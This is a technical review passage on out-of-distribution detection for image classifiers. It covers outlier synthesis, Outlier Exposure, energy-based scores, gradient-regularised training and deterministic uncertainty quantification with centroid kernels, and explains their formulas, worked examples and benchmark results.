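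The Gaussian assumption is the weakest part of VOS. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) repeats an objection by Kumar and colleagues that a vector unlikely for one class may fall in the middle of another. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), known as NPOS, makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution and reports an FPR95 13.4 points lower than VOS for about the same training time. NPOS also uses a different classification loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the Gaussian assumption. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that runs many detectors under common conditions, NPOS leads VOS by 2.1 and 3.5 points on two measures and trails it by 2.6 and 3.1 on two others.

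### Generated outliers since 2024

Researchers still generate boundary samples, most often in feature space. *ARES* (2025) argues that earlier generators never leave the region of the training data. A rough calculation for VOS supports this. If features have 1,000 dimensions and really are Gaussian, a typical vector lies about 31.6 standard deviations from its class mean, because small deviations in many directions add up. The least likely of 10,000 such vectors lies only about 8% farther out. ARES pushes its samples across a wide range beyond the boundary, then uses a training term to separate their energy scores from those of the real data.

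*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) runs Markov chains, sequences of random steps, between neighbouring class clusters and collects outliers along the path, so a single batch contains vectors with different degrees of unfamiliarity. In its experiments, the method considerably outperforms both VOS and NPOS on a standard benchmark. However, each new method in this line is reported to improve on its predecessors, and the mixed OpenOOD results for NPOS are a reason to wait for an independent test.

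*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training features vary least, and places outliers along them. This resembles the perpendicular shifts that Vernekar and colleagues applied to pixels in 2019, since few training examples lie in those directions. The method is meant for near-OOD detection, such as telling unseen animal breeds from known ones. The paper also describes a limit of every method that samples features. If the network maps normal and abnormal inputs to the same place, synthetic outliers will overlap with normal data, and training on them can't separate the two.

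Researchers have continued to synthesize outliers as images, and better generators have made this more attractive. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) uses no generator and instead makes outliers from training images by adding input gradients and shuffling pixels. It reports better detection than VOS and NPOS in all five of its comparisons. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies synthetic outliers to object detectors for street scenes.

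*Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (September 2026) generates outliers with diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. Earlier generators mostly relied on a substitute for low likelihood, such as classifier uncertainty (used by Lee and colleagues) or distance in feature space. The new method controls likelihood directly during sampling, so it needs no specialised architecture or training objective. Low likelihood is an imperfect sign that an image is unfamiliar, however, because generative models can assign high density to simple unfamiliar images. A sampler that targets low likelihood would tend to leave these out.

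## Training on real outliers and smoothing the score around them

Real images and text are plentiful, so a network can train on unfamiliar examples without a generator. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich call this Outlier Exposure. They collect a large dataset of auxiliary outliers, train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them, and rely on this behavior generalizing to other kinds of OOD inputs.

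### Outlier Exposure

The loss is almost the same as the confidence loss that Lee and colleagues used with generated samples:

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)]

The second term is the cross-entropy against a uniform label. It affects the logits exactly as the KL term in the confidence loss does, and the two differ only in where the outliers come from.

For networks trained on small images, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For larger images they used ImageNet-22K, which covers about 22,000 classes, and for text, sentences from Wikipedia. They usually fine-tuned an ordinary trained classifier, for ten epochs on images or two on text. They set λ using noise and distorted training images, such as photographs with shuffled patches or inverted colours, and never tuned on the OOD test sets.

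Training on real outliers raised the softmax score's AUROC, averaged over eight OOD sets, from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, and from 66.5% to 90.6% for Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. For a classifier of short questions, AUROC rose from 82.1% to 99.3%. The paper's FPR95 figures are not comparable with those given here, because they count false alarms on familiar inputs at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. In the paper's rerun of the GAN method on CIFAR-10, GAN samples raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning that network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

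The averages hide large differences between OOD sets. Some of the AUROC figures, in per cent:

| Training data | Auxiliary outliers | OOD test inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Tiny Images | Icons and emojis | 96.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | SVHN | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
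| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | ImageNet-1K | 63.0 | 86.5 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet it became better at rejecting emojis. Outlier training can therefore transfer to a very different kind of image, although this classifier was good to begin with. The two failures were on near-OOD tests. Training with ImageNet objects as outliers did little to help the scene classifier detect a new type of scene.

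The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network came from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and further classes added little. Using 50,000 of the 80 million images in Tiny Images worked almost as well as using a much larger sample. The outliers also had to look enough like the training data. Text classifiers improved significantly when the researchers preprocessed the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the training text, probably because the network could otherwise distinguish the two by superficial cues.

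Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test inputs but slightly weakened detection of noise. This is evidence against Lee and colleagues' proposal to train only on boundary samples.

Outlier Exposure can also reduce density models' tendency to assign high likelihoods to simple unfamiliar images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich fine-tuned a density model trained on CIFAR-10 so that its log-likelihoods for CIFAR-10 photographs exceeded those for outliers by a margin. Its AUROC for detecting SVHN's images of house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, which means it no longer tended to assign them higher likelihoods than the photographs but still detected them poorly.

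### The energy score and its margins

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax score with the energy score, which VOS later used in training:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Their paper calls −S(x) the energy, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high score. S is slightly above the largest logit, f_max, when one logit dominates.

With three classes, the logits (12, 4, 4) and (8, 0, 0) both give a confidence of 0.9993, but the energy scores are about 12 and 8. The two scores are related by

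log max pₖ(x) = f_max(x) − S(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have both a larger f_max and a larger S, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

They also argue that the score is aligned with the density of the inputs, because cross-entropy training tends to raise it on training examples. This guarantee is weak, because adding 5 to every logit for an input raises S by 5 and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine the level of the score, and whether unfamiliar inputs get lower scores has to be tested.

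On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, switching from the softmax score to the energy score without retraining cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. The improvement was mostly at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to widen the gap between familiar inputs and outliers. They added 0.1 times the following term to the cross-entropy:

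L_energy = E_in[max(0, m_in − S(x))²] + E_out[max(0, S(x) − m_out)²]

The margins m_in and m_out are fixed numbers, with m_in the higher of the two. Suppose they are 15 and 5. The photograph with a score of 11.19 then incurs a penalty of 3.81², or 14.5, and the house number with a score of 7.11 incurs 2.11², or 4.5. Once a familiar input scores above 15 or an outlier scores below 5, its penalty is zero. (The main text of the paper appears to list the candidate margins the wrong way round. As printed, they would let the same score satisfy both terms and create no gap.)

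For an outlier whose score S is above the margin m_out, the derivative of the energy term with respect to logit k is 2(S − m_out)pₖ. This is positive for every class, so a training step lowers all the logits, the largest one the most. The derivative for Outlier Exposure is instead pₖ − 1/K, which sums to zero over the classes, so a step evens out the logits without lowering their average.

In their comparison, Liu and colleagues used Tiny Images as outliers and the same training settings for both methods. The results, in per cent:

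| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no outliers | 51.0 | 5.2 | 80.4 | 24.0 |
| Energy score, no outliers | 33.0 | 5.2 | 73.6 | 24.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.5 | 5.3 | 58.1 | 24.3 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3 | 4.9 | 47.6 | 24.6 |

Energy fine-tuning was the best detector on both datasets and had almost no effect on classification. When CIFAR-100 was the training set, it still accepted nearly half of the OOD inputs as in-distribution.

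### Penalising the gradient of the score

The margin loss controls the score only at the training points. Two outliers can have the same low score, but if the score rises steeply near one of them, a slightly different image could pass as familiar. Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a paper from the ECCV conference, addressed this by also penalising the slope. Their method, GReg, uses the gradient of the energy score with respect to the input:

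L_grad = E_in[1{S(x) ≥ m_in} · ‖∇ₓS(x)‖] + E_out[1{S(x) ≤ m_out} · ‖∇ₓS(x)‖]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient penalty therefore applies only to familiar inputs that already score above the upper margin and outliers that already score below the lower one. If an outlier still has a high score, flattening the score around it would extend the error to nearby inputs. The margin loss corrects these inputs first, and the gradient penalty is then meant to keep the score correct nearby. The full loss is the cross-entropy plus 0.1 · L_energy plus L_grad.

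For a small change d in the input, the score changes by approximately ∇ₓS(x) · d, which is at most ‖∇ₓS(x)‖ times the length of d. The penalty pushes the length of the gradient towards zero, whereas a two-sided gradient penalty pushes it towards a chosen positive value. The average gradient still grew during training with the penalty, but much more slowly than without it.

Sharifi and colleagues extend the argument from tiny steps to a neighbourhood using the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a familiar input x scores above the detection threshold γ, and the score can change by at most L per unit of distance within a ball of radius ε around x. Every input is then safely above the threshold within a distance of

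min(ε, (S(x) − γ) / L)

If S(x) is 12, γ is 8 and L is 2, the safe distance is 2 if ε is at least 2. Halving L doubles the distance, up to the limit ε. The same reasoning applies to outliers below the threshold.

Computing the Lipschitz constant L for a deep network takes a lot of computation, so the method uses the size of the gradient at x instead. The justification is that a ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost every input, so its Lipschitz constant there equals the size of its gradient. This is true of the logits, but the energy score is a nonlinear function of them. For example, with two logits t and −t, the slope of the energy score is 0 at t = 0 and 0.995 at t = 3. A small gradient at one point therefore doesn't bound the slope throughout the region, and the region may be tiny. The penalty encourages a stable score but doesn't guarantee one for the trained network.

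A flat score around each training point is useful only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are well separated. That assumption is reasonable for telling house numbers from photographs of animals, but less so for telling apart two similar breeds of dog.

### Choosing outliers by cluster and energy

With a large pool of outliers, a network trains on only some of them in each round. If the most difficult ones are chosen, they may all come from one small region. GReg+, the second version of the method, combines the gradient penalty with a sampler designed to avoid this problem.

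At each step, the sampler computes the feature vectors of a batch of outliers and rescales them to the same length. K-means clustering then sorts them into as many clusters as there are familiar images in the batch, which is 64 in the CIFAR experiments. For the margin loss, the sampler takes the outlier with the highest energy score from each cluster, because it looks most familiar to the network and so has the largest error to correct. For the gradient penalty, which needs outliers that the network already recognises as outliers, it takes the one with the lowest score. Each step in the CIFAR experiments therefore uses 128 outliers from 64 parts of feature space.

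The results below give FPR95 in per cent for DenseNet networks. LINe is a post hoc detector that keeps only a network's most important neurons and weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINe, no outlier training | 14.8 | 35.2 | 39.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | 21.8 | 60.5 | 55.1 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 11.3 | 64.4 | 45.2 |
| GReg | 7.9 | 56.3 | 47.3 |
| GReg+ | 11.3 | 30.6 | 35.1 |

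The abstract reports a 4% improvement in FPR95 on ImageNet, which is the 4.4-point difference between GReg+ and LINe (the paper's text gives it as 3.68). The gradient penalty alone did not produce this improvement, since GReg had a higher FPR95 than plain energy fine-tuning, although its AUROC was 1.5 points better. Sharifi and colleagues trained the classifier on only ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes and used the other 990 as outliers.

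An ablation on CIFAR-100 tests the two parts of GReg+, the sampler and the gradient penalty. The sampler without the penalty reached an FPR95 of 31.8%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 30.6%. DOS, an earlier method that also clusters outliers, reached 34.9%. Most of the improvement over energy fine-tuning therefore doesn't come from the penalty. Some of it may come from training from scratch rather than from the sampler, because the researchers trained GReg+ that way on CIFAR and only fine-tuned GReg. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had found that training from scratch with outliers usually improves detection.

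The penalty improved methods without clustering more. It cut the FPR95 of energy fine-tuning by 8.1 points on CIFAR-100, and it cut that of POEM, which selects outliers by posterior sampling, from 59.3% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10 the penalty helped on all three architectures tested, but clustering made the DenseNet result worse. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is easy enough for the network to learn from all the outliers without selecting among them.

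These methods can also reduce accuracy substantially. An ordinary WideResNet classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy was 88.2% with energy fine-tuning, 89.6% with GReg, 83.1% with GReg+ and 78.9% with DOS. The losses were smaller on DenseNet, where GReg+ reached 89.9%, compared with 94.0% for the ordinary network. Liu and colleagues had found no loss from energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, so the loss seems to depend on the outliers and training settings. Sharifi and colleagues used 300,000 random images in place of Tiny Images, which had been retracted.

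### Guarantees around OOD inputs

A gradient describes the score at a single point. Hein and colleagues instead trained against the worst case in a whole neighbourhood, in a method called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Their added term is

λ · E_noise[max over u with ‖u − x‖∞ ≤ ε of log maxₖ pₖ(u)]

Here x is a noise image, made by smoothing either random pixels or a training image with its pixels shuffled. The condition on u allows every pixel to change by up to ε, which is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each training step searches within that range for the image that gives the most confident prediction, and trains the network to lower that confidence.

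A CIFAR-10 network trained on the noise images without the search had 10% confidence on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, but 98.5% on worst-case inputs nearby. ACET lowered the second figure to 11.2%, with little effect on classification accuracy. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, against 8.9% for ordinary training, and on the other three datasets the two differed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

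Training the CIFAR-10 network for robustness around noise raised its AUROC for detecting house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%, but slightly lowered it for CIFAR-100 (from 85.6% to 85.2%) and LSUN scenes (from 87.2% to 85.8%). Outlier Exposure did better on real images, probably because it trained on real images.

The theorem on ReLU confidence also applies to networks trained with ACET. With ACET, the median factor by which Hein and colleagues had to magnify noise to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. They also prove no limit on the trained network's confidence near an OOD input, so a confident prediction may exist there even when a search finds none.

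A certificate replaces the search with an upper bound. One way to obtain it is interval bound propagation, which follows the possible range of each number through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, and a and b can each move by 0.1, its output can move by at most 0.3. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each logit that holds for all inputs in the neighbourhood. Suppose a network has ten classes and the ranges show that no logit can exceed another by more than 1. Its confidence is then at most

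1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 0.23

throughout the neighbourhood. If the largest possible gap is 5, the limit is 0.94, which is true but useless. A network can learn to lower the bound on outliers, just as ACET lowers the highest confidence that its search finds.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) pursued certified detection of this kind in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Each certificate covers all images within a chosen distance of one OOD input, and only those. Another input needs its own calculation, which may give a much weaker bound. Accuracy can fall because the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and the same weights must keep them narrow and classify familiar images. Judging by its title, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) aims to keep that loss of accuracy small.

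Confidence far from the data needs a different kind of proof, and Hein and colleagues concluded that it also needs a different architecture. One option is to mix the classifier's probabilities with equal ones:

w(x) · pₖ(x) + (1 − w(x)) / K

If the weight w(x) falls to zero away from the training data, the confidence must fall to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and w = 0.1, it cannot exceed 0.19, however confident the original network is. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) addresses the problem of guaranteeing low confidence away from the training data. Such a guarantee is useful only if w is low for unfamiliar images, because an image with a weight near 1 can still get high confidence.

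### When training and test outliers are alike

The main objection to training on real outliers is that the test outliers may resemble those used in training. A network trained to reject millions of web photographs may do well on a benchmark of other web photographs but badly on the inputs it receives in use.

To avoid direct overlap, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. This prevents the network from memorising test images, but the remaining outliers can still share subjects, cameras and processing with the test set. Their Places365 results fit the objection. The gain was large on ImageNet-1K, which comes from the same larger collection as the outliers, but there was almost none on unseen types of scene. The emoji result is evidence that resemblance isn't always necessary for a gain.

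Li and colleagues found in 2025 that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their tests with unseen classes, but not on MNIST, probably because its digits differ so much from natural images. It also significantly reduced classification accuracy on familiar images and on familiar classes in a new style. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images can also lower its confidence on a cartoon of a cat, which it should still label as a cat.

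The choice of outliers and training settings can determine whether Outlier Exposure does better or worse than the softmax baseline. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.2% for Outlier Exposure with Tiny Images, about ten points above the baseline. Sharifi and colleagues, using their 300,000 images and a different WideResNet, measured 65.7%, about ten points below it. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods that find unknown objects in road scenes, notes that studies use different outlier sets and that little research examines how the choice affects detection.

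One response is to separate the OOD data used for training more strictly from the data used for testing. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides its OOD data into near and far groups and trains on one when testing on the other, since overlap would inflate AUROC. Another is to treat the result as a rough upper bound. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) does this for a plant-disease classifier trained with an extra class for known OOD images, because an operator would rarely have labelled examples of future OOD inputs.

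*BootOOD* (2025), which proposes a method without real outliers, argues that even a carefully chosen outlier set may miss the fine distinctions between similar classes. MixOE, described in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), tries to make outliers more useful for near-OOD detection. It blends familiar images with outliers and trains the network to be less confident on the blends, which fills in some of the space between the two sets. In tests by Sharifi and colleagues, MixOE still detected near-OOD inputs less well than DOS and GReg+, which use better sampling. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD inputs, the FPR95 was 51.5% for MixOE, 22.7% for DOS and 18.5% for GReg+. But MixOE classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.1% for GReg+ and only 78.5% for DOS.

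## Class centroids with a two-sided gradient penalty

Outlier Exposure and the methods derived from it need outliers that resemble whatever the network will receive in use. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which trains on the labelled data alone. DUQ replaces the softmax with distances to one reference point per class, so an input can be far from every class. It also adds a gradient penalty intended to keep unfamiliar inputs from landing near those points. "Deterministic" means that the score comes from one pass through one network, without random sampling or an ensemble.

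### From features to a score

DUQ keeps the layers that produce the feature vector z and drops the final linear layer and the softmax. Each class c has its own weight matrix W_c and a centroid e_c, which is a list of n numbers. To compare an input with class c, DUQ multiplies z by W_c, takes the mean squared difference from the centroid, and converts it into a kernel value between 0 and 1:

D_c = (1/n) · ‖W_c z − e_c‖²

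K_c = exp(−D_c / (2σ²))

The length scale σ sets how quickly K_c falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, the setting used for images, a mean squared distance of 0.002 gives K_c = 0.905, a distance of 0.02 gives 0.368, and a distance of 0.1 gives 0.007. The class with the largest K_c is the prediction, and that value is also the detection score.

Kernel values don't have to sum to one. Suppose an input lies at a mean squared distance of 0.1 from one centroid and 0.14 from two others. Its kernel values are 0.007, 0.001 and 0.001, so the input fits none of the classes. A softmax over the same three exponents (−5, −7 and −7) would give the first class a probability of 0.79, because a softmax depends only on the differences between the exponents.

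The separate matrices let the network ignore a feature for one class and still use it for another, so there is less reason to remove the feature from z altogether. They also take up more memory as the number of classes grows. Each matrix in the CIFAR-10 experiments is 512 by 512, so ten classes need 2.6 million weights and a thousand would need 262 million.

Classifiers of this type are radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues had presented as an architecture that avoids high confidence far from the data. DUQ's guarantee is weaker because it applies the kernel to learned features instead of the input. Far from the data, growth in the features drives a softmax classifier's confidence to 1. In DUQ, the same growth normally moves W_c z away from the centroid, so K_c falls to 0. But if W_c z doesn't change as the input moves in some direction, K_c stays the same however far the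 input moves that way.

### Training the centroids

LeCun and colleagues used kernel outputs with convolutional networks in 1998, but researchers soon switched to the softmax because the centroids were unstable and the training signal faded. Van Amersfoort and colleagues addressed the fading with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

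Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the correct class has a kernel value of 0.905 and two wrong classes have 0.368 and 0.007. Their loss terms are 0.10, 0.46 and 0.01, so most of the loss comes from the first wrong class, whose centroid is too close.

For the correct class, −log K_c equals D_c / (2σ²), because the logarithm cancels the exponential. An image far from its centroid therefore gets a strong pull towards it. If the loss were the squared error (1 − K_c)², its slope would be proportional to K_c, and an image at K_c = 0.007 would hardly move.

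Gradient descent adjusts the layers and the matrices but not the centroids. After each batch, DUQ instead updates a running count N_c and a running sum M_c for each class:

N_c ← γ N_c + (1 − γ) · (number of class-c examples in the batch)

M_c ← γ M_c + (1 − γ) · (sum of W_c z over those examples)

e_c = M_c / N_c

The momentum γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, with equal numbers of examples in every batch, a centroid moves 0.1% of the way towards the batch average at each step, so the network trains towards nearly fixed targets. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced this update in 2017 for learning discrete codes. Training can still be unstable because the loss keeps pushing features away from the wrong centroids, which makes the centroids drift apart without settling. Van Amersfoort and colleagues stopped the drift with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

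With these changes, using kernel outputs did not reduce accuracy. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ correctly classified 92.4% of Fashion-MNIST and 94.2% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.4% and 94.1% for softmax networks of the same design.

An image can get a low score because it is unfamiliar and lies far from every centroid, or because it is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or an 8. If half of the training images that look like this digit are 3s and half are 8s, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. DUQ can produce these values by placing the two centroids close together and mapping the image between them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues have no formal way to tell the two cases apart. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty scores also flag ambiguous but familiar images, and this objection applies to DUQ too.

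### Feature collapse

Distances between features are useful only if unfamiliar inputs have features unlike those of the training data. The loss is computed only on the training set, so a network can map other inputs to the same place as the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this problem, in which clearly different inputs get nearly the same feature vector, feature collapse. Li and colleagues' experiment gives an example with photographs, in which the features of dogs overlapped those of cats.

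Their example has two input features, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise. The best possible classifier uses only x₁, since x₂ carries no information about the label. The input (1, 1000) is plainly out of distribution, because its second value is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. But a network that has learned the best classifier can give it the same features as (1, 0), in which case no score computed from those features can distinguish the two inputs.

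Whether a detector should flag an input with x₂ = 1000 depends on what x₂ measures. That value is worth a doctor's attention if the two numbers are medical readings, but the classifier is right to disregard it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data can't settle the question, because x₂ doesn't help predict the label in either case.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that collapse, which discards much of the input, may even improve a classifier's performance on the training distribution, for instance when the network relies on a spurious correlation. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) finds that Gaussian processes, models that become uncertain away from their training points, are also vulnerable to collapse when they work on learned features. Such a model is suitably uncertain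 about inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data, but it can't respond to an unfamiliar input that the network maps close to them.

DUQ's own loss encourages a related effect called neural collapse, in which variation within a class disappears, because the loss term for the correct class is zero only when every image of the class lands on its centroid. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects neural collapse to feature collapse. However, neural collapse concerns familiar inputs, so a class could shrink to a point while unfamiliar inputs still land elsewhere.

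### A target for the input gradient

A network whose features respond to changes in the input is less likely to collapse, and the input gradient measures that response. Most gradient penalties work in the wrong direction for this purpose. GReg, for example, pushes the gradient towards zero. A constant function satisfies any such limit perfectly, and it is also the most extreme case of collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore penalise gradients that are too short as well as those that are too long:

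λ · [‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1]²

Training adds this term to the loss. It takes the sum of all kernel values, computes its gradient with respect to the input, and compares the squared length with 1. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. A one-sided version has no effect until the length exceeds 1:

λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)

With λ = 1, the two versions give these penalties:

| Gradient length | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
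|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

The one-sided penalty only limits how steep the function can be. The two-sided penalty also makes a flat function costly.

Gradient penalties go back to 1992, when Drucker and LeCun proposed one called double backpropagation, after its two backward passes through the network. An ordinary training step uses one backward pass to find how the loss changes with each weight. A gradient penalty needs one to obtain the input gradient and another to find how the length of that gradient changes with each weight. Drucker and LeCun sought only to push the gradient towards zero, so that the network would generalise better to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez did the same in 2018 to make networks more interpretable and harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input.

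The two-sided form comes from work on generative adversarial networks. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and the theory requires its Lipschitz constant to be at most 1. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) imposed this limit by penalizing gradient lengths other than 1. The choice of 1 has a mathematical basis in this setting because the ideal discriminator has a gradient of exactly that length at points between suitably matched real and generated samples, as *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains.

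No such result supports DUQ's target of 1, which is a convention. Its meaning depends on the units of the input, because doubling every pixel value while leaving the outputs unchanged would halve the gradient. Experience with GANs doesn't clearly favour the two-sided form either. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, the two-sided form produced better images than the one-sided form in 100 trials and worse ones in 77, a difference that was not statistically significant. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that later work, including *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019), favours the one-sided penalty for GANs, and they base their case for the two-sided form on their own experiments.

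The sum of kernel values is also a practical choice because it is a single number with a single gradient. Penalising the gradient of the feature vector would be more direct, but each entry has its own gradient, which makes 512 per image in the CIFAR-10 network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to estimate the overall magnitude of these gradients from random combinations of the vector's entries. The estimates worked on a two-dimensional problem but were too noisy on larger datasets.

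### How collapse can survive the penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the penalty speculative. They admit that a network could apparently satisfy the penalty and still collapse its features, and that more work is needed to explain why the penalty helps.

The argument is incomplete because a gradient points in only one direction. A length of 1 means that the sum of kernel values responds to changes in that direction, but it doesn't guarantee a response to changes at right angles to it. In the two-feature example, the network can reach a gradient length of 1 by responding to x₁ alone, so the input (1, 1000) still gets the same score as (1, 0). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, which leaves 3,071 directions that the penalty doesn't control at that image.

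The features of a class can also stay bunched together. An image exactly at the centroid incurs the full penalty if the other kernel values are negligible, because K_c is at its maximum there and its gradient is zero. But a tiny displacement can avoid the penalty. With σ = 0.1, an image with K_c = 0.99 lies at a root-mean-square distance of only 0.014 from its centroid. K_c changes there by 1.4 per unit of distance, so the gradient has length 1 if the distance changes by about 0.7 per unit change in the input. The classification loss for the correct class is only 0.01. Every training image of the class could stay this close to the centroid and still satisfy the penalty.

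The penalty also does little to correct a gradient that is nearly zero. If s is the gradient's length, the penalty changes with s at a rate of 4s(s² − 1), before multiplying by λ. At s = 0.5 the rate is −1.5, which pushes the length up towards 1. At s = 0.01 it is only −0.04, and for a flat function it is zero. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* instead uses the penalty (s − 1)², which has a rate of about −2 near zero. DUQ's penalty may therefore help prevent collapse during training but do little to reverse it after it happens.

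An invertible network would rule out collapse, because it always maps different inputs to different features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried one with DUQ's kernel outputs, and it worked well in two dimensions. On images, it needed a great deal of memory because it had no layers that reduce the size of the data, and they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. They concluded that reducing the dimension is an important reason image classifiers work.

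That failure reflects a wider conflict between sensitivity and accuracy. A classifier improves partly by learning to ignore irrelevant changes, such as where a cat is in a photograph. Forcing the features to respond to changes in the input makes the classifier represent some of the irrelevant ones. The architecture can handle irrelevant changes that are known in advance. Convolutional layers, for example, treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. For other irrelevant changes, a stronger penalty may improve detection but increase classification errors.

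### Evidence from two dimensions

The clearest support for the two-sided penalty comes from two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 points and mapped its score over the surrounding plane. With the two-sided penalty, the score was high on the crescents and low everywhere else, including the gap between them. Without a penalty, regions of high score extended far beyond the data, and the one-sided penalty left similar regions.

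They also trained a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several softmax networks trained from different random starting weights. It was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the crescents. An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs through disagreement among its members, but this problem is so simple that they all learned nearly the same boundary.

This is the only experiment in the paper that compares one-sided and two-sided penalties, and the results are pictures from one dataset. The dataset is also two-dimensional, which is unusually favourable to the penalty because a gradient leaves only one direction uncontrolled.

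### Clothing against handwritten digits

For images, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST with MNIST digits as the OOD inputs, and on CIFAR-10 with SVHN house numbers. AUROC in per cent:

| Detector | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.3 | 90.6 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8 | 86.1 |
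| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5 | 92.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.2 | not given |
| Generative likelihood ratio | 99.4 | 93.0 |

The softmax and DUQ networks in each column share an architecture. The last two rows come from earlier tests by Ren and colleagues, which used other networks. Mahalanobis distance, from the other 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, measures distances between the features of an ordinary classifier. The likelihood ratio uses generative models to separate an image's foreground from its background. These models take much more computation to train than DUQ's three convolutional layers.

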